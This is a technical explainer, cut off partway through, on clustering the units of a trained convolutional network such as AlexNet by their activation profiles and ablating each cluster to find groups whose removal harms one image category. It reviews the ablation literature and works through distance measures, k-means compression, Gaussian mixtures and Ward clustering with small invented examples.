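# Clustering the units of a trained convolutional network to find groups whose removal selectively harms one input category

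## Why researchers remove groups of units from a trained network

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. It has hundreds of thousands of internal units, and nobody specifies before training what each one will do. One way to find out what they do is to sort them into groups that respond alike to images, switch off one group at a time, and measure which kinds of image the network then gets wrong. If switching off a group ruins the network's recognition of animals but barely affects its recognition of furniture, the group presumably contributes something specific to animals.

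Suresh and Carter described this procedure for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in a 2020 University of Colorado Boulder poster, *Using pre-trained neural networks to validate the impact of distinct clusters*. A short 2021 abstract covers MobileNetV2, a lighter network designed for phones. Neither is a peer-reviewed paper, and both omit details needed to repeat the work. The case for removing whole groups rests largely on better documented experiments in which researchers removed one or two units at a time and encountered the limits of that approach.

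### The parts of an image classifier

A convolutional network passes an image through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous layer's numbers. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The last layer gives a score to each of 1,000 labels, such as "goldfish" or "tow truck", and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

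Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies each input value by the corresponding weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the activation of one unit, so the same filter produces a different unit at each position. A unit's activation is large when its patch of the image contains the pattern the filter matches, such as an edge at a certain angle in an early layer or perhaps something closer to a wheel in a late one.

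A unit in a convolutional layer is one filter at one image position, and a channel is all the units that share a filter. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions, so it has 96 channels and 290,400 units. Suresh and Carter count 658,272 units, which they call neurons, in the whole network. Fully connected layers have no positions and therefore no channels, and each of their units takes input from the entire previous layer.

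### Ablation

Ablation, which some researchers call "lesion", means switching off chosen units in a trained network without retraining it. The simplest method is to hold a unit's activation at zero, but there are others, and the choice of method affects how much damage results. Switching off a unit is a bigger intervention than deleting a weight. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, set single weights to zero and point out that this cuts one connection but leaves the rest of the unit working.

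The idea of removing units from a network comes from brain research. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how experimenters damage neural tissue in a controlled way and observe what the brain can no longer do. In one example, removing a class of neurons from the visual cortex of cats revealed those neurons' role in how the cortex comes to divide its cells between the two eyes.

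Damaging a brain region can show whether a task depends on it, which recording its activity cannot do. A region may be active whenever a person looks at a face and still contribute nothing to recognising the face. If recognition fails once the region is gone, the region was needed. Researchers cannot damage people's brains for an experiment, and Suresh and Carter give this as their reason for turning to artificial networks. Experiments on animals are less precise than those on artificial networks, as Morcos and Barrett (2018) note in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. In an artificial network, a researcher can switch off any combination of units and then, as the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) stresses, measure the response of every remaining unit. The researcher can then restore the network exactly.

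### What the loss of a single unit does

The natural units to try first are the ones that look meaningful. Many networks contain "cat neurons", which respond strongly to pictures of cats and weakly to everything else. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than the rest. They scored each unit by its class selectivity:

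selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. For example, a hypothetical unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In convolutional networks they removed whole channels, which they call units, as this report does.

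Removing more selective units did not tend to cause more damage. In a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, the photograph collection from which AlexNet gets its 1,000 labels, selective channels were again no more important than others.

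These figures pool all the classes, however, which can hide large losses on individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at each class separately. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and its last convolutional layer has a channel that responds to beds. Removing that channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Every class has the same number of test images, so a loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by about 0.06 of a point.

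The bed channel was not an exception. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, and more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Selectivity was also informative after all, since removing a more selective channel tended to do more harm to the class it affected most.

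Zhou and colleagues then removed channels in sets. For a given class, they removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class given those already removed. On average, removing the first five channels reduced accuracy on the class by about 28%, and removing the first ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random sets made a negligible difference. Some advantage over random sets was inevitable because the search chooses channels by the damage they do, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large difference.

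Zhou and colleagues say the two 2018 papers do not conflict, and *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) shows how both can be right. In one fully connected layer of AlexNet, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues found 597 selective units whose removal slightly improved the network overall. Removing such a unit made the network worse on the unit's own category and better on the others. The effects were very small, and the test used only the five best-recognised images of each category, but the same pattern appeared in VGG-19, a deeper classifier. A selective unit seems to help its own class and slightly hurt the others, so the effect of removing it, totalled over all classes, is near zero. Category-specific damage has since been found outside vision. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in an audio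 model, switching off neurons specific to certain musical genres affected classification more than switching off random ones.

### Redundancy

Removing units one at a time can miss the role of units that duplicate each other. Suppose that two units both respond to fur, and that the later layers need only one of them. Removing either one alone has no effect, so an experimenter would conclude that neither matters, even though the network can no longer distinguish cats from cushions when both are removed.

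Meyes and colleagues used a network small enough to check for this directly. It had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and it classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing one first-layer unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. They then removed units in pairs, which did more damage than the two single removals added together. In one case, the network still classified more than half of all the sixes correctly after losing either unit alone, but misclassified those same sixes after losing both.

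This toy network has no convolutions, so on its own it would be weak evidence for claims about AlexNet. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found the same thing in somewhat larger networks, which were also fully connected. In their explanation, most networks in practical use have far more units than the task requires, so removing one often has a negligible effect and reveals little about its role. They therefore removed units cumulatively.

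Training can also make a network's units redundant. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random share of the units at each step. Morcos and colleagues observe that a network can become robust to dropout by storing copies of the same information in several places. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, removing any one channel from that layer did much less harm to any class, because the information about each class had spread across the layer.

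A network can spread information about a category across many units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a penalty on class selectivity to the training of a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. Average selectivity dropped by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, but accuracy fell by only about 2%. The network could therefore classify images with almost no units that responded mainly to one class, such as cats, which suggests that the information lay in combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos also suspect that earlier studies may disagree because they relied on single-unit ablation.

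Removing units together can also do less damage than the sum of single removals. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of gene activity in cells, cites tests on 20 pairs of related features. For every pair, removing both features had less effect than the two single removals added together. This would be expected if both features feed the same later step and losing either one already disrupts it. Because backups make the joint effect larger than the sum and overlapping damage makes it smaller, the experimenter can't predict the effect of removing a group from single removals and has to remove the group and measure it.

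Language models show the same problem. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ranked neurons by how much damage their removal did, separately on each half of the data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.059 for single neurons, which is noise, and 0.781 for groups of 100. Mishra also reports that single-neuron effects cancel one another within a group, but this result is less firm than the gain in reproducibility, because most of those effects are smaller than rounding error and their sum is hard to interpret.

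Redundancy seems to vary from group to group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons tied to the use of "an" before a vowel, and removing any one of them has almost no effect. In a group that copies earlier text, removing one particular neuron raised a measure of disruption from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Too many groups to test

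The remaining difficulty is choosing which groups to remove. The 20-unit layer of Meyes and colleagues has 190 pairs and about a million possible groups of all sizes, which is few enough to test exhaustively. AlexNet's 658,272 units form about 217 billion pairs, which would take nearly 7,000 years to test at one per second. The number of possible groups of all sizes for AlexNet has 198,160 digits.

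The step-by-step search of Zhou and colleagues avoids most of this, but it needs a new round of tests for every channel it adds, and it handled whole channels in one layer, which has only a few hundred. Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters with similar weights from VGG-19. Clustering by response instead groups units from across the whole network that respond alike, so the experimenter has only a modest number of candidate groups to test. This works only if units that back one another up land in the same cluster and are removed together, and a cluster could easily miss a backup that responds somewhat differently.

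The procedure of Suresh and Carter has five steps:

1. Describe each unit by its activations over a fixed set of images. This list of numbers is the unit's activation profile.
2. Cluster the units by the similarity of their profiles. Because 658,272 units are too many for some clustering algorithms to handle comfortably, a simple algorithm first condenses them into 65,827 summary points, and a further algorithm groups those.
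3. Switch off all the units in one cluster and leave the rest of the network as it is.
4. Test the damaged network on two super-categories, which are broad classes, such as animate and inanimate things, that each pool many of the 1,000 labels. The deficit on a super-category is performance before ablation minus performance after it, and the performance gap is the deficit on one minus the deficit on the other. With invented figures, a cluster whose loss costs 50 points on animate images and 5 on inanimate ones has a gap of 45.
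5. Repeat the exercise with different numbers of clusters, and keep the number that gives the widest gap under cross-validation, a routine that splits the images into parts and holds each part back in turn as a check.

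## Describing units by their activations and compressing them with k-means

The units' activation profiles form a table with one row per unit and one column per image. Two units count as similar if their rows are close by some measure of distance.

Suresh and Carter do not report which images they used, how many they used, whether they rescaled the activations or how they measured distance. Each of these choices can change which units share a cluster, and therefore which units the experimenter switches off together.

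### Choosing the images

A unit's profile can only reflect differences that the images bring out. If the only dog pictured in the set is a terrier, a unit that responds to terriers and a unit that responds to all dogs may have the same profile. The mix of images also matters, because the distance between two units adds up their differences over all the images. If nine-tenths of the images show animals, the units' measured similarity will depend mostly on how they respond to animals. Even a random sample of ImageNet is lopsided, since more than a hundred of its 1,000 labels are dog breeds.

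Suresh and Carter describe their targets as "units with similar activation for a targeted super-category", which may mean that they used images from one super-category at a time. If so, two units could share a cluster because they respond similarly to animals, even if only one also responds to furniture. Removing that cluster might then harm recognition of both animals and furniture.

In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) grouped the channels of InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, by comparing the 200 images that activate each channel most. They didn't compare channels on all 1.2 million images because each channel responds to only some of them. They scored the similarity of two channels as the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists with 100 images in common would score 100/300, or 0.33. Much longer lists would have made most channels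 look alike, because the lists would have contained nearly the same images.

### Raw or standardised activations

The most familiar measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two profiles. Its square is the sum, over all images, of the squared difference between the two activations. Some units respond much more strongly than others, though, and Euclidean distance counts a difference in strength like any other difference. Here are three invented units and four images:

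| Unit | Cat | Dog | Sofa | Chair | Standardised profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

Units A and B both respond only to animals, but the distance between their raw profiles is √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. Unit C responds only to furniture, yet its distance from A is √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4. Clustering the raw profiles would group A with C.

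Standardising a profile means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every profile a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes A and B identical and leaves C at a distance of 4 from both. The researcher has to standardise the rows of the table, but many software routines standardise columns by default, which here would rescale the values for each image and leave A and B different.

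Once the profiles are standardised, Euclidean distance is equivalent to correlation, which measures how closely two profiles rise and fall together whatever their scale. Berthold and Höppner (2016), in *On Clustering Time Series Using Euclidean Distance and Pearson Correlation*, show that for two standardised profiles over T images, with correlation r,

squared distance = 2T(1 − r)

The squared distance is zero between perfectly correlated units and 2T between uncorrelated units. It is 4T between units with opposite profiles, such as A and C, which is 16 for four images. Choosing between Euclidean distance and correlation therefore mostly means choosing whether to standardise.

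Standardising usually makes sense for finding units that respond to the same things, but it can exaggerate responses that hardly matter. A unit with activations of 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0 has the same standardised profile as B, even if its responses are too weak to affect later layers. A unit with the same activation on every image has a standard deviation of zero, so standardising it would require dividing by zero, as Berthold and Höppner point out. The researcher has to leave such units out or put them in a group of their own.

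### Before or after the ReLU

The researcher can record activations before or after the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. For example, if two units produce 3, −1, −1, −8 and 3, −8, −1, −1 on the same four images before the ReLU, their correlation is 0.22. After the ReLU, both units produce 3, 0, 0, 0, and their correlation is 1.

Later layers receive only the values after the ReLU, so those values seem the better choice for studying what units contribute to the network's answer. But a unit whose value before the ReLU is negative on every image gets a profile of zeros. It may respond strongly to something missing from the image set, yet its profile is identical to that of a unit that never responds to anything.

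### Why distances lose contrast

With many images, most pairs of units are nearly the same distance apart, as the formula for standardised profiles helps to explain. If two units respond independently, their correlation over T images typically differs from zero by only about 1/√T. With 100 images this is 0.1, so the squared distance is typically within about 10% of 2T. With 10,000 images it is within about 1%, and the nearest unrelated unit is hardly closer than the farthest.

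*On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012) measures this effect with relative contrast, the average distance from one point to the others divided by the distance to the nearest. A value near 1 means that the nearest point is barely closer than a random one. Contrast fell as the number of dimensions grew. It fell more slowly when the dimensions were correlated, and in the paper's experiments it was higher when most of the numbers were zero. Each dimension of an activation profile is the response to one image. These profiles probably benefit from both properties, since similar photographs produce similar responses and the ReLU produces many zeros.

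The number of columns can therefore be a poor guide to the severity of the problem. One collection that He and colleagues tested had 10,000 numbers per image, about 2% of them nonzero. Its contrast was 1.66, close to the 1.78 of a collection with only 384 numbers per image. In both collections, 71 dimensions were enough to capture 85% of the variation. Two other collections needed only 40 and 22 dimensions, and their contrasts were above 4. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) also reports that many real data sets have few underlying dimensions and are less affected by the problem as a result.

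Low contrast doesn't always lead to the wrong neighbours. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) treated each observed point as a true position plus noise, and worked out how often the noise changes which of two candidates is closer. The result depends on how fast the gap between the two true squared distances grows with the number of dimensions. If the gap grows more slowly than the square root of that number, the chance of picking the truly closer candidate approaches 50%. If it grows faster, the truly closer candidate almost always remains closer after noise is added, however strong the noise.

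Suppose one unit has a correlation of 0.5 with unit A and another has a correlation of 0.3, and these correlations hold as the number of images, T, grows. The gap between their squared distances from A is then 0.4T, which grows much faster than the noise, which grows as √T, so more images make the ranking more reliable. But if the extra images produce only incidental responses, the gap stops growing while the noise continues to increase. The proof also assumes that the noise in each dimension is independent, which is doubtful when many images show similar things.

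In simulations by Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), reported in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, groups became easier to separate as the difference on each measurement increased and as more of the measurements differed between groups. For this procedure, a balanced set of animate and inanimate images is probably more useful than a much larger set chosen without regard to the categories.

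### Where AlexNet's units are

The sizes of AlexNet's layers add up to exactly the total that Suresh and Carter give if one leaves out the 1,000 scores in the last layer:

| Layer | Positions | Channels | Units | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 55 × 55 | 96 | 290,400 | 44.1% |
| Conv2 | 27 × 27 | 256 | 186,624 | 28.4% |
| Conv3 | 13 × 13 | 384 | 64,896 | 9.9% |
| Conv4 | 13 × 13 | 384 | 64,896 | 9.9% |
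| Conv5 | 13 × 13 | 256 | 43,264 | 6.6% |
| Two fully connected layers | none | none | 8,192 | 1.2% |
| Total | | 1,376 | 658,272 | |

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), who designed the network, report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that it has about 650,000 units. The two fully connected (dense) layers have 4,096 units each.

Units at convolutional positions make up 98.8% of the table, and the first layer alone makes up 44%. K-means gives every row the same weight. If the 65,827 summary points were divided among the layers in proportion to their units, about 29,000 would describe the first layer and only about 820 the two dense layers. Suresh and Carter do not report the actual division, which depends on how varied each layer's profiles are. First-layer filters mostly match edges and patches of colour, which occur in pictures of almost anything,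 so a large part of the table probably describes units with little connection to any one category.

Position also affects which units have similar profiles. Each first-layer unit takes its input from a patch 11 pixels wide, and neighbouring units are 4 pixels apart. Two neighbours with the same filter therefore share 7 of their 11 columns of pixels and are likely to have similar profiles. Two units with the same filter in opposite corners receive unrelated patches and may have quite different profiles. A cluster of units can reflect where things tend to appear in photographs as well as what those things are.

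### Clustering channels instead

The alternative is to give each channel a single row. AlexNet would then have 9,568 rows, 1,376 for channels and 8,192 for dense units. These form about 46 million pairs, and storing each distance at 4 bytes takes only 183 MB, so the researcher could skip the compression step. Results would also be easier to compare with the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, who removed whole channels. However, the layers would still be unbalanced, because the dense layers would now make up 86% of the rows.

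To reduce a channel to one number per image, the researcher combines its activations at all positions, typically by taking their maximum or average. The maximum shows whether the channel's pattern appears strongly anywhere, while the average also depends on how much of the image the pattern covers. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a tool for displaying activations, gives some evidence for combining positions. When activations were compared position by position, images of the same class were about as far apart as images of different classes. Summarising each channel first produced a clear difference. These distances were between images, not units, but a likely cause of the poor separation is that the same object can appear anywhere in a picture, which would affect the profiles of individual units too.

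Describing a channel by a single number per image discards location. Park and colleagues point out that a channel that responds to cars and another that responds to roads may be active on the same street photographs. The two would then look alike, even though they are active in different parts of the picture. Park and colleagues separate such channels in a second step, which checks whether their active areas overlap. Clustering individual units retains some of the location information. It can also produce a cluster that contains only part of a channel, such as the central positions where the subject of a photograph usually is, which clustering whole channels cannot do.

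Channels look like the better starting point for learning what kinds of thing a group helps to recognise. Their profiles depend less on where objects are, and there are few enough channels to compare every pair directly.

### How k-means works

K-means divides n profiles into k clusters, where the researcher chooses k. Each cluster has a centre, which is the average of the profiles in it. The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

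J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − p_c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the profile of unit i, c(i) is the cluster that contains it, and p_c(i) is the centre of that cluster. J is the total squared error from replacing every unit's profile with the centre of its cluster.

Finding the smallest possible J is computationally intractable in general, as *GEM-KMeans* (2026) explains, so most programs use a quick approximate method known as Lloyd's algorithm. It starts with k provisional centres and alternates between two steps:

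1. Assign each unit to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the units assigned to it.

Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm eventually stops, but it may stop at a poor clustering. For example, suppose four invented units have activations (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1) on two images. The best two clusters pair the units that are close together, with centres at (0, 0.5) and (10, 0.5) and a J of 1. But if the algorithm starts with centres at (0, 0) and (0, 1), it assigns the unit at (10, 0) to the first and the unit at (10, 1) to the second, because those centres are slightly closer. The centres then move to (5, 0) and (5, 1), no unit changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with a J of 100.

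If the two starting centres are different units picked at random, this happens one time in three. Arthur and Vassilvitskii, in *k-means++*, reduced the risk by picking the first centre at random from the data and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. In the example, this cuts the chance of a bad start to one in 202. They also proved that the resulting J is, on average, at most a multiple of the smallest possible value, and that this multiple grows only with the logarithm of k.

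K-means can still give different clusters from different starts. Berthold and Höppner ran it from different random starts on 16 collections of time series and measured how much the clusterings disagreed, where zero means they agreed. The disagreement was between 1.17 and 1.27 on a collection they divided into 50 clusters, and zero on one they divided into two. Suresh and Carter do not report how they chose their starting centres or whether they repeated k-means from other ones.

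### Compressing 658,272 units to 65,827 points

Suresh and Carter set k to 65,827, a tenth of the number of units, and call the result a "10-fold data reduction", meaning compression by a factor of ten, not cross-validation. Each cluster centre summarises ten units on average, but a particular centre might represent a single unit or several hundred. This step reduces the number of rows in the table, which are units, and keeps all the columns, which are images. The typical analysis that Dalmaijer and colleagues describe instead reduces the number of columns before clustering.

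The compression is needed because some of the later algorithms use the distance between every pair of points. *Efficient Clustering with Quality Guardrails for LLM-based Recommender Systems at Industry Scale* (2026) reports that the memory needed for k-means grows in proportion to the number of points, but for Ward clustering, one of the algorithms Suresh and Carter use next, it grows with the square of that number. Storing the distances for all 217 billion pairs of units at 4 bytes each takes about 867 GB. The 65,827 summary points form about 2.2 billion pairs, whose distances take about 8.7 GB and fit in the memory of an ordinary computer.

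The compression is also slow, however. Each pass of basic k-means compares every unit with every centre, which requires computing 43 billion distances. Five passes compute as many distances as the full table would contain, but k-means doesn't have to store them.

Setting k this high is also unusual. *e-means* (2026), which introduces a faster form of k-means, mostly tests it with 4√n to 32√n clusters, which would be about 3,200 to 26,000 for AlexNet's units. In additional tests with 1,000 points per cluster, the new method took one to four passes to match the error that Lloyd's algorithm reached in 25. It is less clear whether the gain would be as large with only ten points per cluster, but the clustering step would probably take much less time today than it did in 2020.

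Another way to save memory is to form rough groups first and then compare points in detail only within each group. Park and colleagues do this with their channels, and *Efficient Clustering with Quality Guardrails for LLM-based Recommender Systems at Industry Scale* uses a similar two-stage design. The risk is that similar points may land in different rough groups and never be clustered together. That paper reports that this happens more often when the rough groups are random batches than when k-means forms them. Summary points carry the opposite risk, since two units that share a summary point stay together for the rest of the procedure, even if they should be apart.

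### What the compression discards

The list of summary points does not include how many units each point represents. Suppose one point represents 90 units with an activation of 0 on some image, and another represents 10 units with an activation of 10. The average of the two points is 5, but the average of the 100 units is 1. A researcher can avoid this error by keeping the counts and using them as weights in later steps. Suresh and Carter do not report doing so.

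K-means also loses much of the information about density. One centre can represent many nearly identical profiles with hardly any error, so placing more centres among them reduces the error very little. A thousand near-duplicate units might become a single isolated point, and a later algorithm that searches for dense regions would miss them.

K-means also produces k clusters whether or not the units form natural groups. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a small convolutional network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with an added penalty that pulled its units towards digit-specific responses. The responses changed from a continuous spread to tight clusters, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. A network can evidently perform well with or without distinct groups of units, and k-means would have returned k clusters for either version. Imposing clusters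 in this way does no harm in a compression step, provided that each summary point is close to the units it represents.

Rare units are the most likely to be far from their assigned centre. Suppose five units share an unusual profile whose squared distance from the nearest centre is 100. Giving them their own centre would reduce J by about 500. If adding a centre to a broad group of 5,000 units would instead reduce each unit's squared error by 0.2, it would reduce J by 1,000. Dividing the broad group therefore reduces J more, even though it leaves the five rare units attached to a centre that describes them badly.

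Lloyd's algorithm may also leave an outlying point in a larger cluster when the best clustering would give it its own. *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025) reports that standard programs occasionally did this in simulations with one-dimensional data. The suspected cause is that the programs stop early.

Clusters of loosely related units can absorb other units for a different reason. Berthold and Höppner created a noisy cluster of rising series, a less noisy cluster of falling series, and ten extra series that belonged equally to both. K-means put nine of the ten in the noisier cluster. Averaging poorly correlated profiles cancels out most of their highs and lows, leaving a nearly flat centre that is moderately close to everything. When they rescaled each centre to have a standard deviation of 1, the ten series split evenly between the clusters. The correction made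 little difference on the real data sets, so the effect may often be small.

The same flattening affects the summary points. If ten standardised profiles have an average pairwise correlation of 0.9, the variance of their mean is 0.91, close to the original value of 1. If the average correlation is 0.2, the variance falls to 0.28. Distances between summary points then no longer correspond to correlations unless the researcher standardises the points again before the next step.

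Mistakes at this stage affect the ablation, because each unit goes into whichever final cluster its summary point joins. K-means could split a small group of units that respond only to animals among several unrelated summary points, and the experimenter would then never remove the whole group at once. A researcher could estimate how often this happens by calculating the correlation between each unit and its summary point and looking at the lowest values in each layer. The dense layers need particular attention because they contribute so few of the rows.

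## Grouping the summary points: mixture models, Ward clustering and HDBSCAN

A summary point represents ten units on average, and switching off ten of AlexNet's 658,272 units would probably have no measurable effect, so the experimenter needs larger groups. Suresh and Carter formed these groups by clustering the summary points with "algorithms such as mixture models, ward clustering and HDBSCAN", but they do not report the settings or which algorithm produced the clusters they removed. Suresh (2021) does not name a clustering algorithm for MobileNetV2 in *How are animate and inanimate categories differentiated*.

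The three algorithms can group the same points differently, because each has its own definition of a group. Six invented units are enough to show this:

| Unit | Mean response to animate images | Mean response to inanimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Animate pair | 9 | 1 |
| | 8 | 2 |
| Inanimate pair | 1 | 9 |
| | 2 | 8 |
| Mixed pair | 5 | 5 |
| | 5 | 4 |

A real profile has one activation per image, but this example uses two numbers per unit so that a reader can check every step by hand. The grouping of the mixed pair matters most, because if that pair joins the animate pair, removing "the animate cluster" also removes two units that respond to furniture.

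### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture model treats the profiles as random draws from several overlapping, bell-shaped clouds, known as components. Component j has a centre μⱼ, a share wⱼ of all the points, and a covariance matrix Sⱼ, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The density of points at a profile x is

p(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Sⱼ)

For profiles over T images, the bell curve N is

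N(x; μ, S) = exp(−½ (x − μ)′ S⁻¹ (x − μ)) / √((2π)^T |S|)

where the prime marks a transpose and |S| is the determinant of S, which is small when the cloud is narrow.

The researcher chooses the number of components, and a program estimates everything else. The usual method is the EM algorithm, which starts from provisional components and alternates between two steps:

1. Expectation: for each point i, calculate the probability that it came from component j, which is rᵢⱼ = wⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Sⱼ) / Σₗ wₗ N(xᵢ; μₗ, Sₗ).
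2. Maximisation: recalculate each component, counting every point in proportion to that probability. With nⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ and n points in all, the new share is wⱼ = nⱼ / n, the new centre is μⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ xᵢ / nⱼ, and the new covariance is Sⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ (xᵢ − μⱼ)(xᵢ − μⱼ)′ / nⱼ.

No pass lowers the probability of the data under the model, so the program stops when another pass barely raises it. As with k-means, it may stop at a poor solution, and different starting values can lead to a different result.

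Suppose the researcher fits two components to the six units, starting at the centres of the animate and inanimate pairs, (8.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 8.5), with equal shares. The variance is fixed at 4 in every direction to keep the arithmetic short. The unit at (5, 5) is equally far from both centres, so its probability of belonging to the animate component is 50%. The unit at (5, 4) has a squared distance of 18.5 from the animate centre and 32.5 from the inanimate one. It is therefore e^(14/8), or 5.75, times as likely to belong to the animate component as to the inanimate one, a probability of 85%.

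The maximisation step then moves the animate centre towards the mixed pair, to about (7.1, 2.7), and raises the animate share to 56%. Both changes increase the mixed units' animate probabilities, to 67% and 88% on the next pass. After several more passes, the probabilities settle at about 92% and 98%. A unit that responds equally to both categories is therefore assigned to the animate component with fairly high probability, because its near neighbour responds slightly more to the animate category.

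These probabilities are soft memberships, which Dalmaijer and colleagues argue in *Statistical power for cluster analysis* describe in-between cases better than k-means, which assigns a point halfway between two centres entirely to one of them. But ablation either removes a unit or leaves it in, so the experimenter has to turn the probabilities into a list of units. Assigning each unit to its most probable component would put both mixed units in the animate group, while requiring a probability of at least 95% would include (5, 4) but not (5, 5). A low cut-off is more likely to capture units that can compensate for one another's removal, but it also includes units that serve other categories. Suresh and Carter report no cut-off.

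The form of the covariance matrix determines the shape of the clouds. A full matrix allows an ellipse tilted in any direction. A diagonal matrix allows a different spread for each image but no tilt, and a spherical one gives the same spread in every direction. With 1,000 images, a full matrix has 500,500 separate values, a diagonal matrix has 1,000 and a spherical one has 1. Twenty components with full matrices would require estimating about ten million values from 65,827 summary points.

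A full covariance matrix can't be fitted properly to a component with too few points. The two animate units lie on a line, so a matrix fitted to them alone has no spread across that line. Its determinant is zero and the density becomes infinite, which looks like a perfect fit. With 1,000 images, a component needs more than 1,000 points to avoid this. Programs usually prevent the problem by adding a small constant to each variance, and a researcher can also make all the components share one matrix.

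Diagonal and spherical matrices avoid that problem but treat the response to each image as independent evidence. Suppose the profiles of the six units listed 50 animate and 50 inanimate images separately, with the same responses and a variance of 4 for each image. The difference between the squared distances of the unit at (5, 4) would grow from 14 to 700. On the first pass, its probability of belonging to the inanimate component would fall from 15% to about 1 in 10³⁸. This near-certainty is false, because 50 pictures of animals are not independent tests of what a unit responds to. When membership probabilities are this close to 0 or 1, the choice of cut-off hardly matters.

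The evidence for mixture models comes from an easier setting. Dalmaijer and colleagues found that k-means reliably detected groups whose centres were separated by an effect size of 4, while soft methods also did well at about 3. Their simulations had 120 observations with only two measurements each, whereas an activation profile covers hundreds or thousands of images. A researcher who wants meaningful soft memberships probably has to reduce the number of columns first.

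### Ward clustering

Ward clustering starts with every point in a group of its own and merges two groups at a time until only one remains. At each step it makes the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between points and the centres of their groups, the same quantity that k-means reduces. For groups a and b, with n_a and n_b points and centres c_a and c_b, the cost of merging is

cost(a, b) = n_a n_b / (n_a + n_b) × ‖c_a − c_b‖²

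For two single units, this is half the squared distance between them. The cheapest merge among the six units therefore joins the mixed pair, at a cost of 0.5. The animate and inanimate pairs follow, at 1 each. The factor for two groups of two is 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) = 1, so the next cost is simply the squared distance between the pairs' centres:

| Possible merge | Difference between centres | Cost |
|---|---|---|
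| Mixed with animate | 3.5 and 3 | 21.25 |
| Mixed with inanimate | 3.5 and 4 | 28.25 |
| Animate with inanimate | 7 and 7 | 98 |

Ward clustering joins the mixed pair to the animate pair. The last merge, which adds the inanimate pair, increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 77.08. If the second mixed unit had been at (5, 5) instead of (5, 4), merging the mixed pair with either of the other pairs would have increased the sum by 24.5. A difference of one in a single response therefore determines which units the experimenter removes.

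The record of merges forms a tree, and cutting it at a chosen height gives the groups. With the merge costs above as heights, a cut between 1 and 21.25 gives the three pairs, and a cut between 21.25 and 77.08 leaves two groups, the inanimate pair and the other four units. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023) shows a Ward tree for one neuron that gives two clusters when cut anywhere between about 16 and 28, and three when cut at 15. A wide range like 16 to 28 suggests that the groups are well separated, while a result that changes with a small shift in the cut is less reliable.

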